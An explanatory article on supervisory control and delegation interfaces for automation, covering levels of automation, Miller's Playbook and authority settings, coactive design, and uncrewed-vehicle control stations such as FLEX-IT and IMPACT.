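# Delegation interfaces for supervisory control of automation

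## What is supervisory control, and where does delegation come in?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it work and steps in when needed, instead of operating it directly. Operators of power stations, chemical plants, modern aircraft and undersea vehicles work this way at least part of the time. Automation here means a machine's execution of a function that a person used to carry out, a definition that Taylor's *What to Automate* (2013) takes from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley.

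Delegation is one way of setting the goals. The supervisor gives a subordinate, human or machine, a task and some authority to decide how to do it, but keeps responsibility for the outcome. A delegation interface lets the operator choose, during the work, what to hand to automation and in how much detail.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulation, built for US Army research, that illustrates the job fairly well. One person supervises an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle at the same time. As the aircraft flies over the terrain, a white square appears in its camera view wherever there may be a target, and the operator zooms in and picks the target's type from a list. The ground vehicle follows preplanned waypoints. When it reaches an obstacle, it stops and requests help,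 and the operator either plots a new route or, if the vehicle can get over the obstacle, sends it on along the old one. Meanwhile, radio messages arrive, some of them for the operator's own call sign, and icons change on a battlefield map.

An operator who had to steer both vehicles by hand would have little attention left for the radio or the map. Leaving the vehicles alone would free that attention, but the ground vehicle would get stuck at the first blocked road, and nobody could correct a wrong identification. A supervisor lets the machines handle their own movement from second to second and steps in at intervals. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo expect people to keep this role in combat even as the machines improve, because commanders change their goals, someone must prevent fire on friendly troops, and events occur that no designer anticipated.

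### The supervisor's work

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the idea its standard form. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, traces the term to an analogy with human staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the supervisor. If a computer takes the place of the staff, a person can have the same exchange with a chemical plant. The comparison with delegation was therefore there from the start, well before anyone built an interface around it.

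In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer closes a control loop. It reads sensors, acts on the machinery, then reads the sensors again and corrects itself without waiting for the person, as an autopilot does when holding an altitude. Sheridan and Hennessy also allow a looser sense, in which the computer only translates the operator's commands into detailed actions, or merges raw data into a readable display, with no immediate feedback of its own. The supervisor may be unable to tell the two apart, since everything the supervisor sees or does passes through the computer. In Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example, which needs hardly any computer, a lift operator sees a passenger approaching and presses the button that reverses the automatic closing of the door.

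Whatever the machinery, the supervisor's work runs through five steps:

1. **Plan:** decide what the computer should control, with what subgoals, and when to shut it down.
2. **Instruct:** program the plan into the computer.
3. **Monitor:** watch the automatic operation and adjust its set points, the target values that the controller tries to hold, while it keeps running.
4. **Intervene:** break into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, to deal with an emergency, or to make repairs.
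5. **Learn:** draw from the experience whatever will make the next plan better.

The steps repeat at different speeds. Monitoring and small adjustments alternate quickly, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and lessons reach the planning stage most slowly. In the army simulation, rerouting the ground vehicle is an intervention followed by a new instruction, while a decision to avoid that valley on the next mission would belong to learning and planning. Sheridan's brief essay *Automation* lists six functions, adding diagnosis of problems between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis matters to the later discussion of failures because an operator can see that something is wrong without knowing which correction would help.

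Industries divide the steps between person and machine differently. Sheridan and Hennessy give the example of nuclear power stations in the early 1980s. An extreme abnormality triggered the emergency safeguards electronically, and the operators took the follow-up actions. The operators managed less threatening faults entirely themselves.

One person can supervise many machines because the control system has layers. An upper-level computer interacts with the supervisor, and lower-level computers each run a particular task. This arrangement keeps the supervisor from following everything at once. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that activities on different levels are only loosely coupled, so each tends to hide the others. This is efficient in normal operation but can make the state of the whole system very hard to work out during a fault. Their ideal system would therefore show the supervisor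 only the information needed for a given decision, in the most understandable form, raise an alert when a condition needed attention, and suggest courses of action or at least lay out their likely results.

### How much the machine does

Automation ranges from a computer that lists options to one that acts without involving anyone. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, divided this range into ten levels. The usual shortened version of the scale follows.

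| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
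| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

If a distracted operator doesn't respond, the automation does not act at level 5 but does at level 6. From level 7 upward, the operator can at best find out afterwards.

A single level of automation poorly describes a machine that gathers and sorts information by itself but leaves the final act to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. For an uncrewed aircraft, pointing the camera is acquiring information, and working out that three moving dots are probably a convoy is analysing it. Selecting which dot to follow is choosing an action, and flying after it is carrying the action out.

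THAAD, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles, shows why the separation is useful. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe its automation as relatively high in acquisition, analysis and the choice of action, but low in execution, so a person decides whether a specific action goes ahead. Averaging the four settings into one level would hide that human control over execution.

Researchers sometimes want a single quantity for comparing designs, however. Christopher Wickens, in a contribution to Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, uses *degree of automation*, which rises when the machine gets more authority and when automation extends to the later stages of choosing and acting. This is a convenient shorthand, but it loses the detail just described.

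Automation changes what people do. In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues presented their classification and also warned that automation can create new coordination work for the operator, who must keep track of the machine's activity as well as the original problem.

### What supervision demands of the person

Mental workload, the demand that a task places on a person's limited attention and thinking, is one of two measures of the operator's condition that recur throughout this research. Designers often introduce automation to reduce workload, but it often fails to do so. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo repeat an example from the psychologist Earl Wiener, who called such automation "clumsy". When air traffic control changes the runway during an airliner's last minutes of descent, the crew must reprogram the flight computer just when they have the least time to spare. Very low workload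 is a problem too. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, advises against both extremes and questions the value of reducing workload for a pilot who already has little to do.

The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. People usually fill in such questionnaires after the work, so their answers depend on memory. Researchers can also give the operator a second, less important task. If performance on that task drops, the main one is presumably taking up more of the operator's capacity, but the second task itself adds to the workload. Workload can also be inferred from physiological signals, as Brian Hilburn and colleagues did for military air traffic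 controllers, using changes in their pupils and in the variability of their heart rate. These signals respond fast, but Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo wrote in 2007 that nobody had yet reliably shown them to be suitable for rugged field use.

The other measure is situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. The three parts come from Mica Endsley, whose 1995 account most of these studies follow. Experimenters measure it by asking the operator questions during the task and comparing the answers with what is actually happening. In the army simulation, yes-or-no questions arrived among the radio messages. Some tested whether the operator had perceived a fact, and others tested whether the operator understood its meaning. The experimenters also altered icons on the map and recorded how many changes the operator noticed. Both methods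 are indirect, and neither tested the ability to predict what will happen next, which is arguably what a supervisor needs most when deciding whether to step in.

Low workload does not guarantee good awareness. An operator with nothing to do may feel comfortable but have lost track of the machine. In *Delegation Interfaces*, Parasuraman and Miller (2006) list impaired awareness among the known drawbacks of automation, along with added workload and training. According to the FAA's standard, users cannot sustain awareness of a system passively, so they need meaningful tasks at every level of automation. Lisanne Bainbridge made a related point in 1983 with her "ironies of automation". The chief irony is that automation leaves people to handle the hardest moments and takes away the practice that would prepare them.

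Oversight is the operator's ability to notice that delegated work is going wrong, understand why, and correct it in time. Awareness helps oversight and overload reduces it, but the direct test is whether operators catch failures, and how fast. Several of the FAA's minimum requirements support this ability. An automated system should keep the user informed of its mode, intent, function and output, report its own failures, and allow manual override. Manual override is of little use to a pilot who has not noticed the fault or has misread it.

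### Fixed and changing divisions of labour

For decades, designers usually divided work between people and machines by consulting a list. Paul Fitts published the most famous one in 1951. It set out what people do better and what machines do better, so designers could assign each function permanently. Hancock and colleagues describe how the field later moved away from this one-time allocation. Taylor attributes many of automation's disappointments to the same practice, in which designers settle the type and level of automation in advance and the operator has to work with what they chose.

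That arrangement is *static* automation. In the experiment by Hilburn and colleagues, the controllers had a software aid that worked out the best descent path for each aircraft. In the static version, the aid was always on, regardless of traffic. In another version, it came on only when traffic density passed a threshold. This is *adaptive* automation, which changes its own share of the work in response to events or the operator's state. If the controllers switched the aid on and off themselves during the shift, it would be *adaptable*, because the operator would be changing the automation's share.

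Real systems can combine the two. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for US Army helicopter crews, adjusted its help to the state of the mission, and also let the crew specify before take-off the conditions under which it would take on tasks. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a trade-off between the two approaches. Automation that changes by itself may surprise the operator, but leaving the change to the operator gives them one more decision to make.

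People who manage other people can vary how they delegate without redesigning anyone's job. A manager can tell an experienced assistant to have a site surveyed by noon, walk a newcomer through the same job step by step, forbid one route and leave the rest open, or take back half the work when something comes up. In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed giving supervisors of machines the same freedom. Fixed divisions of labour lacked it, and under adaptive automation the machine controlled the changes. In their approach, the operator delegates at whatever level of detail suits the moment, using a model of the task shared with the machine. They built a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions, based on the metaphor of a sports team's playbook. They had to limit the work of giving instructions, because a supervisor gains nothing by delegating if briefing the machine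 takes more effort than it saves.

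## What can an operator hand over, and with how much authority?

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, expected this kind of delegation to improve situation awareness, even out workload and make people more willing to accept automation. The theory behind the proposal came from Miller's earlier work on how people manage other people. In *Delegation Architectures*, which began as a talk at a 2003 NATO workshop, Miller points out that commanders have been getting results from independent human agents for thousands of years.

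Miller lists six requirements for a delegation relationship:

1. The supervisor stays responsible for the outcome and keeps the authority that goes with that responsibility.
2. The supervisor can give detailed instructions or loose ones, as they see fit, within the limits of what the subordinate can do.
3. The subordinate knows the field and has real skill in it. The greater the skill, the more the supervisor can hand over, including decisions.
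4. The supervisor knows the subordinate's limits. Where there is doubt, the supervisor gives more explicit instructions and watches more closely.
5. The two share a language for talking about tasks, goals and constraints. It has to be easy to use, and to work when time is short as well as when there is plenty.
6. Each act of delegation marks out an area within which the subordinate may decide. The subordinate may still have to check in before certain steps, but the more authority it has, the less work is left for the supervisor.

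The first and last requirements are in tension. Handing over more decisions saves the supervisor more work, but they still answer for every decision, including the ones they never saw. The fourth requirement should keep this tolerable, but it is probably the hardest to meet with a machine. A manager learns an assistant's weak spots over months of working together, while an operator may have to learn a machine's from little more than a training course.

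Miller's own effort went mostly into the fifth requirement, the shared language.

### Five ways to instruct a subordinate

Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction. Each puts a different obligation on the subordinate.

| The supervisor gives | For example | The subordinate must |
|---|---|---|
| A goal: a state of the world to bring about | "Put that airfield out of action" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
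| A plan: a series of actions | "Fly an airfield-denial mission" | Follow the plan whatever comes of it, or report that it can't |
| Things to avoid | "Don't fly through this valley" | Avoid them, or report that it can't |
| Things to include | "Meet at this point afterwards" | Include them, or report that it can't |
| A policy: a statement of what matters more and what matters less | "Reconnaissance traffic comes before routine weather reports" | Get as much value as it can, by the policy's measure |

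Delegating a goal gives a subordinate more discretion than delegating a plan, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. A subordinate given a plan is finished once it has flown the mission, even if the airfield is still open, whereas one given the goal of closing the airfield must look for another way. A careful supervisor would therefore usually specify things to avoid and things to include along with the goal. Miller intended the methods to be combined in this way.

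A policy is for cases where the supervisor has no single outcome in mind, or has to give orders well before anyone knows what will happen. Miller and colleagues built one for a battlefield communications network that could not carry every message at once. The commander writes rules in advance that give each kind of request an importance between 0 and 1. One rule might give 0.2 to any request for weather information, while another might give 0.8 to requests for weather information from a particular satellite, made as part of the zone reconnaissance task on behalf of a particular division. The system checks each request against the rules in order, and the first rule that fits sets the importance. The specific rules have to come first, because otherwise the general weather rule would apply to the reconnaissance request and give it 0.2.

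Commanders and their superiors may set different policies, so the system also has to reconcile them. In Miller's illustration, a local commander's policy assigns a request a value of 0.9, and the next commander up assigns it 0.5. The second commander has specified that the superior's value overrides the subordinate's, so the request goes up at 0.5. The top commander's policy assigns it 0.7 and averages the two, for a final value of 0.6. A superior could also treat their own value as a ceiling or a floor.

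Policy is the only method in the table that does not require the machine to report failure. This makes sense because some option always scores best, so a machine following a policy never strictly fails. But it can do steadily worse as conditions deteriorate, and the operator would have to notice this without a report. Miller thought more specific instructions would generally get a commander closer to the intended result, and wanted to keep policy mainly for unfamiliar situations.

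None of Miller's systems offered all five methods. The mission-planning prototypes handled plans and things to include, while separate software handled policy. Miller acknowledged that the work was still at the proof-of-concept stage and had not been rigorously tested on people.

### Why a "level of automation" is a combination

An instruction specifies what the supervisor wants, but not how freely the subordinate may act on it or with what resources. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, separates these questions with the example of an assistant who arranges travel. "Get me to Los Angeles on Monday" hands over more than an order to book a nonstop flight through a certain website and add a car and a hotel. The assistant also has more freedom if they can buy the tickets without clearing every choice first, or if they can spend $5,000 rather than having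 to ask about anything over $100.

Miller's dimensions of delegation are *abstraction*, how high-level the delegated task is; *authority*, how freely the subordinate may decide; and *aggregation*, how many resources go with the task. A supervisor can give one degree of authority over how to do the task and another over how to use the resources. A full description of a delegation therefore includes the task, the authority over the task, the resources, and the authority over the resources.

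Older scales describe delegation in less detail. The ten-level scale measures almost nothing but authority. At level 7, the machine acts and then informs the person, whether it is trimming a rudder or selecting a target. The four-stage model also classifies the work, but Miller considers its stages very coarse categories of tasks. Instead of rating "information acquisition" as highly automated, a designer could state that the automation decides where to point the sensors and reports its decisions to the operator. On this reading, researchers who spoke of a level of automation were already combining authority with abstraction, and Miller added aggregation because military authority so often depends on who owns the equipment.

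In Miller's scheme, the level of automation goes up if any of the dimensions goes up. That works as long as no other dimension goes down. A machine that plans an entire mission but needs approval before take-off is higher in abstraction, but lower in authority, than one that flies a single leg without needing approval. Miller gives no way to weigh abstraction against authority, so there is no fact about which machine is more automated overall.

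### Seven settings for authority

Miller's earlier prototypes had mostly left authority out. They let the automation form any plan within the operator's constraints and then submit it for approval, before or during execution. The 2005 paper proposed seven explicit settings for authority.

| Setting | What the subordinate may do | What the supervisor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Plan and act, with no duty to report | No say in how the task is done |
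| Inform | Plan and act, but must report its decisions and actions | Knowledge of events, with no power to change them |
| Override | Plan and act until the supervisor steps in | The right to change any part of the plan |
| Approval | Plan, but act only on a plan the supervisor has accepted | The decision to go ahead |
| Recommend | Suggest courses of action | The choice of action, and of who carries it out |
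| Monitor | Watch the supervisor's own planning and offer criticism | All planning and all action |
| None | Nothing | The whole task |

The person decides under both Approval and Recommend, but under Approval the machine then does the work, while under Recommend the person may carry out the suggestion by hand. Miller thought "Report" might be a better name for Inform, because a supervisor who can't intervene loses little by hearing about an action afterwards.

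Miller had the most trouble with override, in which the subordinate carries on, perhaps after an agreed waiting period, while the supervisor decides whether to step in. Miller conceded that a person might not be able to step in quickly enough, and that stepping in might itself destabilize the system. The scheme solves neither problem. Miller left them to experiments and to the supervisor, who Miller said "might need some assistance".

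Miller worded the settings in terms of a "supervisor" and a "subordinate" to leave open which of them is the human.

### Overflying a target

Miller's worked example is a *play*, a named task template that both the operator and the automation know. The play, "Overfly target", is to get an aircraft with a suitable sensor close enough to a designated target and take pictures. Its smaller tasks are Achieve Airborne, Fly to Target, Photograph Target and a closing step called Destage. Fly to Target breaks down further into as many Fly-to-Waypoint commands as the route requires.

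An operator uses the abstraction dimension by choosing a task at any level of this hierarchy. Calling "Overfly target" leaves everything below it to the automation. The operator could instead call "Achieve Airborne" and let the automation find an aircraft, then call "Fly to Target" and either let it work out a route or place the waypoints one at a time.

Authority need not be the same all the way down. In Miller's mixed version:

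- **Achieve Airborne has Approval authority.** The automation may propose launching an aircraft or requisitioning one that is already in the air, but it waits for the operator's consent.
- **Fly to Target has Full authority.** The automation chooses the route and flies it without consulting anyone.
- **Photograph Target has Recommend authority.** The automation can suggest how to take the pictures. The operator decides, and may work the camera personally.
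- **Destage has Inform authority.** The automation finishes the mission and reports what it did.

Miller doesn't defend this mix, but it is sensible because taking an aircraft affects other people who may want it, waypoints are tedious to set, and the pictures are the purpose of the mission. On the ten-level scale, the four settings would be roughly 5, 10, 4 and 7. As with THAAD, an average would be misleading. A reader who saw 6.5 would expect a machine that mostly acts on its own, but the operator decides about both the aircraft and the pictures.

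Authority can also vary by resource. For example, if the operator's company has its own drone and the battalion has a better one, the automation might have Full authority over the company's drone but only Approval authority over the battalion's. It could then choose any route, but would need approval before using the battalion's drone to fly it.

Operators would probably not want to set all this by hand for every mission, so Miller allows for defaults. Some come from policy. If the rules of engagement require a human to approve every weapons release, no task that includes one can go above Approval. Others come from what is physically possible. If nobody can inspect a system's individual flight-control commands, those commands have to run at Full or Inform.

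A recent naval design reached much the same arrangement. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organization TNO, compares two interfaces for supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats. In one, the operator picked from tasks that the automation proposed; in the other, the operator set goals and the automation acted on them, subject to later correction. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that grew more urgent in three steps, and neither interface was clearly better. The researchers then designed a mixed version, in which the automation gathers and interprets sensor data largely by itself and ranks possible actions. It carries out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats clear of each other, without asking, but escalatory actions need a human decision.

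Two more experts tried the mixed version, and they too wanted different levels of automation for different steps of a decision. Four people is a very small sample, and van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet fully evaluated the mixed version's claimed benefits. They also warn that an operator who faces several settings at once may lose track of who controls what, a drawback that Miller's example shares.

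Their design shows how easily this can happen. Their "human-approved execution" mode covers two cases that Miller names separately. The system can wait for the operator's explicit approval, which Miller calls Approval, or act without it once a visible veto countdown runs out, which Miller calls Override.

### What the parties need from each other

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, objected to designing by levels at all. They argued that levels describe how independent the machine is but leave out how the person and the machine depend on each other.

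The word "autonomy" causes part of the trouble because it has two meanings. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it cleans a room. The other is self-direction, or freedom from outside control, and a Mars rover under the close command of NASA engineers has little of it. A machine in the middle of the ten-level scale may be able to do every part of a task and yet do nothing until someone asks. Such a machine is fully self-sufficient but not self-directed, so "semi-autonomous" describes it badly. Whether the term fits also depends on how one defines the task. A car that can follow a road but can't cope with traffic is semi-autonomous at driving, but fully autonomous at following empty roads.

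Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a proper order. A machine that fetches a list of options may influence the result more than the operator who chooses from it, if the machine filters the list and the operator has no other way to learn the options. Yet fetching seems a much lesser task than choosing. They add that the scale treats joint work as a sequence of turns. At one level, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", which assumes that the human is watching while the computer works, but the original diagram of what each party does at that level had no stop function. Sheridan and Verplank had devised the scale for a single decision, and later researchers extended it to whole teams.

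The alternative starts from *interdependence*, which *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines as the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage the dependencies in a joint activity. Some dependencies are hard, meaning that the work can't go ahead unless they are met. Delegating to a machine creates new needs, as working with a guide dog does. The dog helps a blind person find the way, but it needs direction about where to go, which it didn't need before the two began working together.

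Other dependencies are soft. Team members don't have to mention that they are running late or that it has started to rain, but the work goes better if they do. Johnson and colleagues believe that handling soft dependencies well often separates great teams from good ones, though they offer this as an observation, not a measured result.

To show what the levels omit, the 2011 paper lists what the person and the computer need from each other at every step of a modified level 6. To approve an action, the person needs the reasoning behind it and some idea of the computer's confidence. To choose an action well, the computer needs the person's preferences. If a designer lets the computer go straight from finding options to selecting one, without waiting for a request, the level of autonomy goes up. But the higher number doesn't show that the person has lost a chance to direct the selection and no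 longer sees the options.

Much of this criticism does not apply to Miller's scheme, which attaches authority to named tasks and so always specifies what the automation is autonomous at. Filtering a list of options can be a task in the hierarchy, with its own authority setting. The two accounts also overlap, because Johnson and colleagues count delegation and authority structures among the relationships that make parties interdependent.

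Miller also came to distrust levels of automation. In a 2017 reply to David Kaber (abstract on ScienceGate's *continuous analog* page), Miller used an ordinary e-mail filter to argue that a single level misrepresents even a simple system, and that researchers do not yet understand human-automation interaction well enough to know which details they can safely drop. In the same debate, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether levels help designers at all (*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*), while Wickens defended them as part of a model of trade-offs (*Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, 2017). The question still matters to regulators. In a review by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cite colleagues who found that assigning each function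 to either a person or a machine is inadequate for shared work. Their example is a computerized procedure that gathers and evaluates plant data but still needs an operator to oversee it.

The objection does apply to how Miller's scheme handles information. The settings specify permissions but include little about what either party must know to use them well. In the mixed version of "Overfly target", for example, cloud might move in over the target while the aircraft is on its way. The automation has Full authority for the flight, so it has to report only a failure, and it hasn't failed because it can still fly the route. The operator, who has to decide about the photographs, therefore learns of the cloud only when the aircraft arrives, whereas a decent human assistant would have reported it earlier.

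The operator can add an instruction to report changes in the weather under this scheme, but somebody has to think of it first. The method in *Coactive Design* is meant to help designers notice such needs. For every subtask, the designer records who could perform it, how reliably, and who else could help. For example, the designer might record that a robot sometimes fails to recognize a coffee mug and that a person could check the identification. The designer then chooses which relationships seem worth supporting and works out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. Johnson and colleagues warn against simply maximizing all three, because too much information can be as bad as too little. For the overflight, a weather report to whoever decides about the photographs would probably be enough.

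## How does a delegation interface turn an instruction into action?

When an operator calls "Overfly target", software has to pick an aircraft, plan a route, check the fuel and translate the result into commands for the engine and control surfaces. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes an architecture for doing this. At the time, an uncrewed aircraft over Afghanistan reportedly kept four or five people busy in flight, much of the time with joystick work. DARPA, the US military research agency that funded part of the project, wanted one person to control five or more aircraft.

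Their Playbook architecture has five parts:

- **User interface.** The operator calls plays here, adds detail and looks over the resulting plan.
- **Shared task model.** This is a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks that operator and automation both use to express and interpret instructions.
- **Planner.** It checks whether an instruction is feasible and fills in what the operator left open. Miller and colleagues call it the Mission Analysis Component.
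- **Event handler.** It takes the finished plan and makes small adjustments from moment to moment while the aircraft carry it out.
- **Vehicle control.** Conventional control algorithms work the engines, flaps and sensors.

The architecture diagram labels the planner's output "provably correct plans", but any such proof covers only what the model contains. Even if the planner proves that a route stays within the fuel limit in its data, the fuel reading could be wrong, or the map could be missing a mast that someone put up last week.

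### The shared task model

Miller and colleagues modelled the aircraft's tasks, since those are what the operator gives orders about, whereas human-factors specialists usually model the tasks that people perform. Their sample model starts with "Perform Mission", which branches into air patrol, air attack and ground attack. A ground attack always includes a flight in (ingress), the attack itself and a flight out (egress). Suppressing the enemy's air defences is optional, but a plan that includes it must use artillery, a decoy or a second attack. The model also fixes the order of some steps. Take-off comes first, and if the aircraft assemble in the air, they must do so before flying to the objective.

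An operator turns this general model into a particular mission by choosing between branches and filling in values, such as the location of the objective. The planner settles whatever the operator leaves open, or the aircraft does so in flight. Specifying everything would be useless. Miller and colleagues give the example of a plan that orders a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at 13:42:27.16, even though nobody can work out the right setting until a fraction of a second before the aircraft needs it.

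The automation may have to reason about individual flap settings, while a person would rarely want to order anything finer than a move to a new position. Designers can set the finest level of detail separately for the automation and the person. If the person's level is too coarse, they lose the detailed control that the interface is supposed to offer.

### Calling "Airfield Denial"

Miller and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a ground-based prototype for planning the missions of uncrewed combat aircraft. The upper half of its screen shows the plan so far. The lower half shows the available aircraft, the ones already in use and a map. At the start, the operator sees three plays: Interdiction, Airfield Denial and Suppress Enemy Air Defenses.

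Suppose the operator clicks "Airfield Denial". A menu offers to plan the whole task automatically or to let the operator flesh it out, and it lists optional subtasks that are feasible at that point. From the task model, the software can already supply the ingress, attack and egress, perhaps with an attack on the air defences before or alongside the main one. But the model can't supply the airfield. The operator has to provide four items:

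1. the target;
2. the home base;
3. a staging point, where the aircraft gather;
4. a rendezvous point, where they meet again.

The operator selects a menu item and then clicks on the map. Because the menu choice comes first, the software records the click as, for example, the mission's rendezvous point rather than just a pair of coordinates.

The operator can now press "Finish Plan", and the planner chooses the aircraft and works out the rest. Miller and colleagues report that as few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft, presumably the play itself and the four required items. In principle, the planner could have picked some of these items too, but the designers often reserved such choices, such as the choice of target, for the operator.

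An operator with more time, or less trust in the planner, can open the ingress, which brings up a blank template. The aircraft can fly in formation or dispersed, and either way the ingress consists of a take-off followed by one or more "Fly to Location" tasks. The operator might set an altitude limit for the take-off, place some of the waypoints, drag two particular aircraft into the plan and then press "Finish Plan". The planner must keep those choices and may decide only what the operator left open.

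The template works well for aircraft that are still on the ground. But an aircraft already in a holding pattern doesn't need to take off, and a sensible assistant would skip that step without being asked. Miller named handling this case as one of the problems still to solve before operators could call plays during a flight.

### What happens when the planner can't comply

If the operator chooses a target beyond the aircraft's range, the planner detects the problem while expanding the play. It breaks each task into subtasks and tracks limited quantities, such as fuel and time, as constraints that link the parts of the plan. Flying to a distant target uses more fuel, which leaves less for the attack and the flight home. If no combination of subtasks fits within the limits, the planner reports why it can't complete the plan. The operator then decides which instruction to relax, because the planner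 does not substitute a nearer target or drop the rendezvous on its own.

As the operator works down through the levels, the planner can also prevent many of these dead ends by greying out options that earlier choices have made impossible. Because earlier choices limit later ones, operators have a reason to settle the most important details first. An operator who starts with a minor preference about the route may later find that it has ruled out the best way of attacking.

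Often several plans are feasible, and the planner selects the one that uses resources best. The operator sees the result and can take back choices left to the planner. This check is necessary because the most efficient plan might send every aircraft down the same valley. The prototype had no command for ruling out the valley, although Miller thought one would be fairly easy to add. A play can also fit the situation badly even when every step is feasible, which affects how well people supervise.

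Instructions can also become impossible to carry out after take-off, through equipment failure, headwinds or enemy action. The event handler makes momentary corrections. Miller wanted the planner to monitor the larger plan and report when it was no longer likely to succeed. Both are necessary, because an event handler that keeps compensating for a headwind could hide the problem until fuel runs short.

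In the prototype, this monitoring was still a plan for the future, and operators could not yet define new top-level plays.

### Policy: scoring the options

The policy interface for battlefield communications works without a play because the commander's rules already set how important each request is. In Miller's account, the rules can refer to four features of a request: who made it, where the information is, where it has to go and what it is about. A separate controller then shares out the network's capacity.

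In the simplest version, the controller either satisfies a request or does not. Miller's group also explored a version with partial credit, in which the requester specifies how fresh, reliable or detailed the information should be. The controller earns points equal to the request's importance for delivering exactly that, and fewer for a late or blurred picture.

The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that the controller adds up the points. The network can carry 10 units of data, and three requests arrive together:

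- The reconnaissance task wants satellite weather data, with importance 0.8. The full version takes 8 units. A coarser version takes 5 and meets 60% of the request, so it earns 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
- A medical team wants video of a landing site, with importance 0.6. It takes 5 units.
- Headquarters wants a routine weather report, with importance 0.2. It takes 2 units.

| Option | Units used | Score |
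|---|---|---|
| Full satellite data and the routine report | 10 | 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00 |
| Coarser satellite data and the video | 10 | 0.48 + 0.60 = 1.08 |
| The video and the routine report | 7 | 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80 |

The controller chooses the coarser satellite data and the video. If the commander had given the video 0.5 instead of 0.6, that option would have scored 0.98, and the medical team would have got no video. The scores are easy to calculate, but their effects are hard to predict, and a commander writing rules days in advance might not see much difference between 0.5 and 0.6.

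Miller's group used the same approach in a tool for airline dispatchers handling disrupted flights. The tool separately weighted the interests of crew scheduling, maintenance, marketing, finance and passengers, among others. Miller also saw how policy could be combined with the Playbook. If a commander calls "Airfield Denial" and ranks it above every other current task, that ranking also implies who should get the aircraft, fuel and network capacity.

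### From the joystick to the play

The 2002 prototype was for planning before a mission. A pilot in the air has less time and may need to intervene more directly. Miller and colleagues expected such a pilot to call short plays, such as "Reconnoiter" with a specified area, and to accept less control over the details in order to act faster.

FLEX-IT, a later design by a team that included Miller, added ways to take control back. Calhoun, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptable Automation Interface for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Systems Control*, describe four control modes between which a pilot can move during a mission. Shively, in *Human Autonomy Integration*, a set of NASA slides, names them:

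| Mode | What the pilot does | What the automation does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Flies with stick and throttle | Leaves the flying to the pilot |
| "Noodle" | Uses stick and throttle to shape the path just ahead | Flies the aircraft along that path |
| Lower-level play | Gives a short spoken command, such as "Hook left" | Flies one simple manoeuvre |
| Higher-level play | Gives a spoken command and settles the plan with the automation | Carries out the steps |

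The noodle, the most unusual of these modes, lets the pilot correct a path without taking over the flying or finding a play that fits. Shively compares this kind of control to asking a car to stay a little farther from a wall. Intermediate modes like this can save a lot of work, since turning on the autopilot took 22 keystrokes in an existing control station that Shively criticizes in the same slides.

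Calhoun and colleagues built the four modes into a laptop simulation. Pilots and video-game players each used it for ninety minutes while thinking aloud, then filled in questionnaires. The results were promising, but this was a preliminary usability test without real aircraft.

IMPACT, a control station from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, extended plays to a mixed fleet of simulated aircraft, ground vehicles and boats defending a military base. To put a building under air surveillance, the operator chooses the play and the place. One piece of software recommends a vehicle based on travel time, fuel and weather, and another finds the quickest route that avoids no-fly zones. The operator can add information the software lacks, such as poor visibility that calls for a different sensor. An early version had 13 plays for 6 vehicles, and a later one had 25 plays for 12 vehicles and allowed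 manual steering.

IMPACT shows operators more of the planner's work than the Playbook prototype did. *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces* (Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues, 2021) describes displays that present several courses of action and track the progress of each active play. IMPACT was a working prototype, but its operators managed only the vehicles' movements and tasks, while someone else interpreted the camera images. Its designers also wanted further research on two-way communication between operator and automation in more complex missions.

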